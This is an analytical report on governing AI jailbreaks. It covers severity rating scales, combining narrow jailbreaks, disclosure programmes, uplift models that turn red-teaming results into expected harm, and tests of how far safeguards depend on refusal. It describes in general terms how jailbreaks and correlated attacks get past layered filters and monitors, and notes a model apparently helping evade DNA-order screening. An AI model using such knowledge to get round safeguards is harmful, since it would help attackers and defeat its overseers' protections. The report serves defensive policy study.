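The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood, then adds the two parts. Capability gain has more influence than in Anthropic's draft because it also sets a ceiling and a floor on the rating. The ceiling should keep a public, effortless jailbreak from getting a top rating if the attacker gains only a little, and the floor should keep a jailbreak with a large gain from being rated trivial because it is narrow or hard to find. The Log4Shell jailbreak of December 2021 should therefore get a serious rating under the Forum's rules without an exception.

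The top scores for capability gain also differ, since Anthropic's depends on how much the answers would help an expert, while the Forum's, as Tom's Hardware describes it, depends on how much of the model's ability the jailbreak releases. If a model were slightly better than existing tools but well below a human expert, a jailbreak that removed all its safeguards might get the Forum's top score but only a low one from Anthropic. A government that set a threshold for action on one scale could not simply apply it to the other.

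Other organisations rate jailbreaks without asking about capability gain at all. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, calculates

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F),

where V is the share of companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which somebody can adapt the technique, and F the average fidelity of the output. A jailbreak that worked on one of five companies and one of ten models, for a single subject, with perfect fidelity, would score 3.65 out of 10, even if the answer were in every textbook. The formula is useful for comparing techniques across companies. It doesn't tell a government whether anyone is in greater danger.

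According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft prefers to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. This suits a business dealing with an attack on its own AI agent. But a developer who receives a report of a new jailbreak has to rate it before there are any consequences, and both severity scales are attempts to predict them.

### When the baseline moves

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, but the resulting rating is valid only for a particular date. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a jailbreak rated critical in January could be rated zero by the end of the year, even if nobody fixes it, because attackers no longer need it. Every rating should therefore include its date and the tools the reviewers used for comparison.

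The comparison also means that ratings can fall as the world becomes more dangerous. If a developer releases a very capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models no longer offer a capability gain, so they get lower ratings.

It is harder to decide whether a jailbroken model should count as an existing tool. Suppose two companies each have a model that can find an unusual kind of flaw, and each model has a known jailbreak. If the reviewers of each model count the other company's jailbroken model as an existing tool, they find no capability gain. Both jailbreaks then score zero, although nobody could find these flaws without one of them.

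The baseline for judging a jailbreak should include only what an attacker can get without breaking another safeguard. Anthropic applied this test in its June statement when it said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. Reviewers need the rule to be clear because an example in Tom's Hardware also counts other models with fewer safeguards among an attacker's alternatives.

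### When minor jailbreaks combine

A serious cyberattack has many steps, and an attacker may need a different kind of help with each. Suppose an attack has five steps and a separate narrow jailbreak exists for each. Each jailbreak would score low for breadth, but together they would cover the whole attack. If each took an expert five hours to find, all five would take 25 hours, about half the average time spent by the people who found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge.

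This is less of a threat if some steps have no jailbreak. If each of the five steps independently has an 80% chance of having one, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8^5). An attacker may complete the other steps with ordinary software or another company's model, but a developer can still frustrate many attacks by protecting the hardest step well.

Anthropic includes breadth in its rating criteria, noting that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack. It also lets reviewers raise the rating when findings are materially worse together. But dangerous combinations are hard to notice, because 20 unresolved minor jailbreaks form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and different companies may hold different parts of the list. Reviewers who rate each report as it arrives will miss some of the dangerous groups. They would do better to start from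 a complete attack and check which of its steps the known jailbreaks already cover.

### When developers grade themselves

Capability gain is the most important score on both scales and leaves the most room for judgement. If a developer gives it a 0 on Anthropic's draft scale, the assessment ends without considering the other three criteria. The rule against lowering a total doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the reviewer has chosen the scores. Anthropic's view of the Amazon finding would presumably lead to CJS-0, while an official who gave the exploit code a 1 for capability gain would have had to score the other criteria too.

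Anthropic has defined "jailbreak" both narrowly and broadly. When a researcher claimed to have got round Fable 5's restrictions shortly after its release, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. Later that month, Anthropic used the term more broadly, counting minor jailbreaks that intrude only into the safety margin. Both uses are defensible, but a company that can choose between them can report few jailbreaks by using the narrower one.

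Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they advertise how well their models withstand outside testers. Most developers also grade reports by unpublished rules, so the same jailbreak might be urgent at one company and unimportant at another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's published scale but want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would include the decision in published statistics. They have an interest in the outcome, since both work with people who find jailbreaks, but their proposal would let outsiders see whether a company regularly gives low grades.

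### Who may know about a jailbreak

A jailbreak's severity can be rated only if someone reports it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to do so. Both run bounty programmes that pay researchers for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

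Any programmes that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have for reporting security flaws exclude jailbreaks. Google says fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique and no assurance that anyone would act on a report. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

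Researchers also take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks the companies' usage rules, and the protections companies promise to people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even when FAR.AI reports a jailbreak, companies dispute its severity, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee they will act.

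There is a good case for some confidentiality. If a working jailbreak for biological weapons became public, people could collect harmful answers until the developer fixed it, and no fix could take those answers back. Even a fixed jailbreak can help attackers, since small changes to an old technique sometimes produce a new one. FAR.AI built its test attacks from published ideas. These are reasons to keep exact prompts and harmful answers secret for a long time, but they don't justify stopping a researcher from telling a government that the jailbreak existed or warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

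Secrecy can also do harm if it removes the pressure to make repairs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that immediate publication leads to 100 uses a day but forces a repair in five days, for a total of 500. With permanent secrecy, there might be only two uses a day, by people who found the technique on their own, but the total would still reach 400 if the developer took 200 days to make the repair. With a 30-day embargo before publication, the total would be only 60 if the developer met the deadline. A deadline helps only when a repair is possible in time.

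Software security has long used such embargoes. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks that would grade reports by one standard, tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each company takes to fix the problem. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT, but it works only if developers choose to cooperate.

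After Fable 5 was withdrawn, Anthropic opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks that already meets several of these demands. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, discuss it publicly once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies. The programme doesn't pay, and it covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is more open than Anthropic's secretive programme for weapons jailbreaks because of outside pressure, not because the risks differ. The greater danger of leaks in biology may also be part of the reason.

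Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the fixes. That promise will be easier to keep if officials and developers agree beforehand on the consequences of each severity rating. A company that fears losing its product over any report has a strong reason to withhold reports from the government, and the confidentiality agreements researchers already sign would let it do so.

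## How can safeguard tests be turned into an estimate of real-world risk?

A severity rating compares one jailbreak with others. Before releasing a model, a developer also has to judge how much harm people are likely to do with it, given everything testers have learned about its safeguards. The developer can't judge this from the number of hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak without also knowing how many people would give up sooner. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute argues that developers need thresholds that connect such measurements to a level of risk.

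### From hours of red teaming to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues wrote an example safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model could, without safeguards, give novices real help with one route to large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It argues instead that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold, measured for instance in deaths or financial damage per year. The threshold corresponds to the risk from a less capable model that needs no such safeguards. The work has five steps:

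1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long each of them takes. It adds the time that account bans would cost.
3. The developer puts these times into an "uplift model", which estimates how many people would still persist and succeed.
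4. It compares the result with the threshold and releases the model only if the risk is lower.
5. It keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

For the uplift model, experts estimate the number of serious attempts a year (a), the average damage from a successful one (D), the chance of success after t days of work, p(t), and the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, f(t). An attempt counts as serious if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. Expected harm per year is

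R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries, including those who soon give up. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where r is the number of requests the model has answered, Q the number of answers an attacker can use per day, and E(r) the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all r of them. Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and can use three a day. With an unguarded model, that takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only on day 90. If 100 people would work for 30 days but only 10 of them would work for 90, the safeguard leaves 10.

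Clymer and colleagues concede that some of the model's assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that safeguards hinder attackers only by taking up their time, and that the number of attempts stays the same no matter how helpful the AI becomes. They want the developer to compensate by choosing values that overstate the risk.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year try to carry out some kind of attack. With the model's help, 5% succeed, and without it, 1% do. If a share s of them persist until they get the model's help, the model adds

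100 × s × (5% − 1%)

successes. The people who give up on the model still try without it.

| Situation | People who get the model's help | Expected successes | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Safeguard holds | 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Jailbreak becomes public | 80 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

If the developer's threshold is one added success a year, the model passes while the safeguard holds and fails once the jailbreak is public. The model reaches the threshold when 25 of the 100 persist.

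The last two rows differ only in persistence, which changes the result eightfold. Day-to-day changes in the result come from persistence, because one forum post can change it overnight, while the number of people who want to carry out an attack changes slowly.

Whether 0.4 is right depends just as much on the other inputs, because they are all multiplied together. If 1,000 people try instead of 100, the model with a working safeguard adds 4 successes, as many as the unguarded model added with 100. If 100 people try but the model raises the success rate only to 2%, even the unguarded model adds 1 success, which is exactly the threshold.

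### Anthropic's argument for its ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic published an argument of this kind in May 2025. The company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for which Anthropic couldn't rule this out. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" these abilities and listed seven criteria.

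| Criterion | What Anthropic offered | What remained a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Map the threats | Advice from outside experts; details kept internal | Whether attackers need weeks of help |
| Defence in depth | Refusal training, filters, later monitoring | How often one attack defeats several layers |
| Red teaming | A public challenge, a reward programme, automated attacks | Whether results for earlier filters apply to the ones in service |
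| Rapid repair | A test of retraining a filter on new attacks | How soon anyone would notice a jailbreak |
| Monitoring | Searches of logs, forums and black markets | How many public jailbreaks would be too many |
| Trusted users | Manual checks on organisations | Whether the checks protect as well as the filters do |
| Other companies' platforms | Internal documents only | Everything, for an outside reader |

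Unlike the developer described by Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic declined to estimate the risk, because nobody has solid real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons. It interpreted its own standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. When it made this commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it set out to end that. The public challenge, in which only four participants answered all eight questions, is good evidence that it succeeded for this kind of filter. But a large improvement can still leave too much risk, and Anthropic had no way to show that the remaining risk was acceptable without a threshold for acceptable risk.

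The automated tests add less. Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 prompts, and the system blocked either the prompt or its answer in 99.7% of cases. Known attacks are an easy test, and a more informative set came from outside red-teamers whose attacks had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The new filters blocked 98.3% of that set, while the earlier ones, which had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming, blocked 93.1%.

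Anthropic also ran a small trial to measure how much a jailbreak helps a novice. It gave 24 people with a technical background but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The people with the unguarded model did significantly better than the others. Those with the jailbreak did no better than those with only the internet, even though they were given an extra day because of technical problems.

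If that held for every jailbreak, the last row of the worked example would show 0 added successes instead of 3.2. But groups of eight can reveal only large differences, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would have the same effect. OpenAI has since found one that barely reduced GPT-5.6's ability on cybersecurity tasks.

The argument depends most on Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrated on jailbreaks that keep working across a whole subject. It admits that someone might instead get a good plan from the model in a short time and carry it out alone, and that it can't be confident how likely this is. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, and its assurance is weaker for them.

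### How detection and repair enter the estimate

Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is one of the few numbers in its argument that an uplift model could use directly. If w is the share of the year in which such a jailbreak is available, the worked example gives an average of

0.4 × (1 − w) + 3.2 × w = 0.4 + 2.8w

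added successes a year. One day in ten gives 0.68, and one day in five gives 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. The developer would exceed it if jailbreaks were available for more than about 78 days a year.

The share w depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. Suppose a new one appears 45 days after the developer fixes the last, and the developer takes two days to notice it and three to fix it. A jailbreak is available on 5 days out of 50, or 10% of the time. If noticing takes 32 days instead of two, the share rises to 35 days out of 80, or 44%, and the average rises to 1.6 added successes.

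Repair is probably the faster part. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, split them by date, and trained a filter on computer-generated variations of the older half. On the newer half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new filter took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to check, though putting it into service could take days. Anthropic said it could often repair a weakness in 1 to 10 days, but a fundamental one might take weeks or months. The retrained filter also blocked 21.5% of a set of harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

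It is harder to test how well a developer notices jailbreaks, because the developer doesn't know how many it has missed. Anthropic paid rewards for reports and hired firms to watch forums and black markets. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that also buys jailbreaks on the black market once they are cheap enough for a novice. These methods work best on jailbreaks that spread. If an attacker keeps one secret, the developer can detect it only through the traffic it produces.

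How long a developer can take to respond to a safeguard failure depends on how long an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues simulated every safeguard suddenly failing. People already partway through an attempt speed up, and others begin with full help from the AI, but nobody succeeds immediately. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that reacts within one month would do so well before then. Anthropic similarly gave itself 30 days to investigate and correct any change that seriously weakened its argument.

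A simple average such as 0.4 + 2.8w may therefore exaggerate the danger of short gaps. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day, so a one-day jailbreak provides only three useful answers. But someone who saved a hundred answers that day could work through them later.

None of these grace periods suits cyberattacks. The model in the GTG-1002 campaign could find and exploit a weakness within hours, so a jailbreak that lasts a week could be enough for many intrusions. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

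### How many attackers, how persistent and how much harm?

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, then at GovAI, tried to estimate these inputs for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic. Righetti multiplied six factors: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a virus, the share who would also overcome the practical obstacles, the share who would want to, the chance that an epidemic follows, and the deaths it would cause.

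He then supposed that AI let ten more in every hundred science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. Without new protections, the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% a year to about 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%), adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

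The number of attackers is one of the weakest inputs. Righetti estimates that about three in 100 million science graduates would attempt an attack in a given year, and rates the public evidence for this figure as low. Nobody can check the rate by counting cases, because it implies far fewer than one a year. He also doubles the rate in the scenario with AI help.

Assuming a fixed number of attempts would be a larger mistake for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) counts attackers and attempts per attacker separately. It also treats a higher chance of success, more attacks, and attacks on better defended victims as separate changes. A criminal who launches 30 attacks a year instead of 10, each with the same 5% chance of success, can expect 1.5 successes instead of 0.5.

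It is also uncertain how many attackers a longer project would deter. Righetti drew on studies of terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, and checked the result against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. He estimates that about half of attackers give up each time the length of the project doubles. Of those willing to spend one month, 32% would spend three months and 16% would spend six, though the last figure could be from 7% to 40%.

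With this curve, the delay model predicts that safeguards deter most attackers only if they cause very long delays. The people who completed Anthropic's public challenge spent 50 hours on average, a little over a week of full-time work. Adding that time to a 13-week project would make only about 9% of attackers give up. Even if each of 60 further answers took three more hours, the minimum for the last question in the challenge, about 69% would persist. For only 10% to persist, the safeguards would have to make the project ten times as long.

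However, the challenge's winners were far better at jailbreaking than most attackers. A novice might need many times longer, or never succeed, and might also fear being reported. If a safeguard stops 90 people in 100, it is probably more because they lack skill than because they are impatient, and a published jailbreak makes that skill unnecessary.

The harm from each success varies even more. Righetti estimates that an epidemic that takes hold would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Natural epidemics are well documented, but there has been no deliberate release of this kind to compare them with.

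### The Hong trial

The remaining input is uplift itself, which the worked example sets at a fivefold increase in the chance of success. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help people with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured uplift without filters, which is the input required for an uplift model.

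The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions for the tasks, which together simulated the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

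The difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

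There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

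If those ratios applied to the worked example's 1% baseline, an unguarded model would add about 0.4 successes per 100 attackers, or 1.6 at the top of the range, instead of 4. A fivefold uplift therefore looks unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

The figure could be different for today's models, because the participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. One of the hardest tasks required the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often named the wrong ones. A newer model that makes fewer of these mistakes might raise the low completion rates. The trial also can't confirm or refute Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1, a much stronger model, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training.

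Testing only novices also limits the result. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. Their participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist, or a novice who had practised for a year, might get much more from the same answers. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials, build a laboratory or avoid the police, so real attackers would probably complete fewer projects. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

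Uplift is much clearer in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants said that safeguards gave them little difficulty in getting the information they needed. A developer would estimate far more risk using the uplift figure from this study than using the one from the laboratory trial. The laboratory result is the better guide for a biological attack, because an attacker has to make the weapon as well as plan the attack.

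### Are such numbers falsely precise?

Critics can object that an uplift model turns guesses into a figure that looks like a measurement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made a related criticism of the evidence itself, finding that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. Righetti notes that two experts on nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs.

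The Hong trial gave a rare chance to check the experts who supply such inputs. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of people with models would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters did best, with 16%.

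The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The median fell only to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. A developer could make its model look safe or dangerous by choosing which experts to ask.

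Cautious inputs can greatly overstate the risk, because the estimate multiplies them together. If a developer overstates each of four inputs threefold, the estimate will be 81 times too high (3⁴). Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

A decision made without numbers still relies on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. Besides public jailbreaks, Anthropic listed six ways an attacker might get lasting help, including theft of the model and abuse of a trusted account, and considered them unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 1% chance a year for each, and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a year is about 6%. At 5% each, it is about 26%, and at 20% it is about 74%. Two readers could therefore agree that all six are unlikely and still disagree about whether to release the model.

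The reply is persuasive as long as the developer publishes the uncertainty along with the estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to calculate that uncertainty. Experts give a range for each input, and a computer draws a value from every range, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible risks, which might show that the model stays below the threshold in 60% of the draws. Decision-makers can then see that the estimate doesn't settle the matter, and which input's range they would most need to narrow.

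Some comparisons are also much more certain than the estimate of total risk. In the worked example, a public jailbreak multiplies the added risk by eight regardless of how many attackers there are or how much harm each attack causes, because those inputs cancel out. The developer can therefore see from the two persistence figures alone that fast repair is very valuable, though it needs every input to decide whether to release the model.

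## When does governance rely too much on refusal?

A release decision, a company policy or a law relies too much on refusal if the risk becomes unacceptable as soon as refusal stops working. One way to check is to imagine that a model's trained refusals and the filters around it all fail for a month, and ask what would still prevent, detect or limit harm.

A bad failure could plausibly last a month. Anthropic said in 2025 that a fundamental weakness in its filters might take weeks or months to repair, and the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues gives itself a month to respond when its estimated risk rises. However likely such a failure is, the test shows how much protection the other safeguards provide, which is hard to see while refusal is working.

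Harm during the month is roughly

A × t × h,

where A is the number of attackers who can use the model, t is the average number of days each of them works before somebody stops them, and h is the harm each does per day. Suppose 40 attackers have accounts. If nothing but refusal protects the model, they get 40 × 30 = 1,200 days of use between them. If the developer reviews its logs and bans each attacker after five days on average, they get 200. If identity checks keep out 36 of the 40 but nobody reviews the logs, the other four get 120. With both measures, they get 20, a 60-fold reduction to which refusal contributes nothing. These invented figures assume that banned attackers stay out and that attackers who pass the identity checks are as easy to catch as the others. An attacker with a stolen trusted account may be much harder to notice.

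### One model, two releases

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so any difference in their results on this test comes from how Anthropic released them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters and Mythos 5 to a few partners with fewer safeguards.

If Fable 5's refusals and filters failed for a month, anyone with an account could use the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's partners. Little would prevent the first attacks. Anthropic could detect some of them by searching past conversations for patterns of misuse, and it has promised that a team will monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It could then ban accounts or withdraw the model, as it did in June. But an AI agent can find and exploit a weakness within hours, so much of the harm from a cyberattack could occur before Anthropic responded.

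The same failure would change much less for Mythos 5, because its users already have a less restricted model. Anthropic guards against misuse there mainly by choosing who gets access, so the release with weaker safeguards relies less on refusal.

Anthropic's preparations fit this reading. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. Its 2025 criteria for models that might help with weapons included measures other than refusal, but the company itself judged how much protection each of those measures had to give.

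### Astra after the Critical rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the policy, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

The framework lists three claims a developer might make about malicious users:

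- Robustness: they can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: if they do get help, the company stops them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't misuse it in this way.

Of the safeguards OpenAI requires, only robustness depends on refusal. It also requires protection against theft of the model and, for some capabilities, against a model that causes harm on its own. Staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. They then report the remaining risk to an internal group of company leaders, which makes a recommendation to top management.

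The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level for cybersecurity until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, the company was still rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports preliminary evidence from the preceding weeks that GPT-6 Astra might be such a model.

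OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Read literally, the 2025 rule forbade even the smaller work until a Critical standard existed, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account when it settled on one. On 1 September, the company rated Astra Critical and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

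That phrase comes from the framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that sufficiently minimising a risk sounds like the right requirement for any dangerous capability, so the phrase conveys almost nothing. The criticism is fair, because a company can satisfy such a rule with strong safeguards or by setting a low bar for what is sufficient, and an outsider can't easily tell which it has done.

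Under the failed-layer test, Astra's public release looks much like Fable 5's. OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to trusted users, but the public uses the same model. Refusals and filters keep other users from those abilities, so if they fail, the limit fails too. Trusted access is an independent layer of protection only when other users can't reach the model at all.

OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for departures from the user's instructions and can pause a task. If a criminal asks for an attack and the agent carries it out, the agent is following instructions, so the monitor may not flag it. The remaining safeguards against that criminal are account reviews, bans and the option to withdraw the model.

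OpenAI says it currently relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make biological misuse difficult for the general public. Without refusals and blocks, only bans are left. The company worries less about any single harmful answer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. That reasoning is sound when one answer slips through, but not if the model answers everything for a month. The remaining obstacles to harm would then be mostly outside OpenAI's control, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work.

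| Release | What still prevents harm | What still detects it | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, public | Little in cyberattack; practical obstacles in biology | Log reviews, jailbreak reports | Bans, withdrawal, repaired software |
| Mythos 5, partners | A small group of vetted users | Log reviews, partners' own controls | Ending a partner's access |
| Astra, public | Little in cyberattack; practical obstacles in biology | Account reviews, jailbreak reports | Bans, withdrawal, repaired software |
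| Any open-weight model | Only obstacles outside the model | Nothing the developer runs | Nothing that recalls the copies |

A release that does badly on this test can still be justified, for example if the developer has good evidence that a month-long failure is very unlikely, or that attackers could do little more with the model than without it. The developer then has to defend that evidence. Having several layers of safeguards is not enough if most of them are forms of refusal.

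### When several layers fail together

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let only 0.1% through if their failures are independent. But if one attack in twenty uses a technique that defeats every layer, at least 5% get through, 50 times as many, even though each layer on its own still misses only 10%.

More generally, let m be the share of attacks each layer misses, c the share that defeats all of them for a common reason, and n the number of layers. If the layers fail independently on the remaining attacks, the share that gets through is

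c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))^n.

With m = 10%, c = 5% and n = 3, this is 5.01%. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce it only to 5.00%. Cutting every layer's miss rate from 10% to 6% would also leave the total at about 5%. But adding a different kind of layer, one that the common technique doesn't affect, would reduce the total to about 0.5%, even if that layer also missed 10% of attacks. Once c makes up most of the total, a developer gains far more from adding a different kind of layer than from improving the existing ones.

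Developers can measure this by taking 100 attacks that got past one layer and trying them on another. If the layers are independent, about 10 should succeed. In the example with the common technique, about 53 would. A safety report that gives only each layer's own miss rate leaves out the most important number, which is how often attacks that get past one layer also get past another.

OpenAI keeps Astra's training to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from its filters and later account reviews so that they don't share weaknesses. This is the right aim, but separate training doesn't guarantee that they will fail in different cases. The filters also depend on a single model. Several fast classifiers, some of which read Astra's internal activations, pass suspicious material to one slower model that decides whether to block the answer. An attack that fools the slower model could therefore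 get through even if the fast classifiers flagged it.

Safeguards outside the AI company can also depend on refusal. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks apply no matter where the customer got the idea, but a model might help someone evade them. OpenAI reports that SecureBio tested how well a version of Astra without biology refusals could do this. Its average score barely differed from that of GPT-5.6 Sol (0.728 against 0.726), but it produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted how efficient and reliable the plan would be in practice. Still, if a model can help with evasion, a failure of refusal also weakens screening when it is most needed.

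### What refusal can't cover

When a hosted model's safeguards fail, the developer can end the failure by repairing them or switching the model off. The developer can't do this for an open-weight model, such as the DeepSeek-V4-Pro that FAR.AI used in jailbroken form, because users control its safeguards, so the failure can continue indefinitely.

Any decision to release weights should therefore rest on what the model can do without refusals. OpenAI's framework treats a release of weights as a change that may require a new safety assessment, and it calls for testers to retrain the model as an attacker would. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, goes further in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer. The developer promises not to release the weights of any model that could significantly help non-experts make chemical or biological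 weapons capable of killing more than 100 people.

A more lasting measure, which METR includes in its example, is to remove dangerous biology and chemistry from the training data so that the model never learns it. This can protect even a downloaded model, because it doesn't depend on refusals that a user could remove. But a user may supply the missing knowledge in the request or through further training. METR's hypothetical developer may require identity checks where supplying that knowledge could greatly increase what the model can do.

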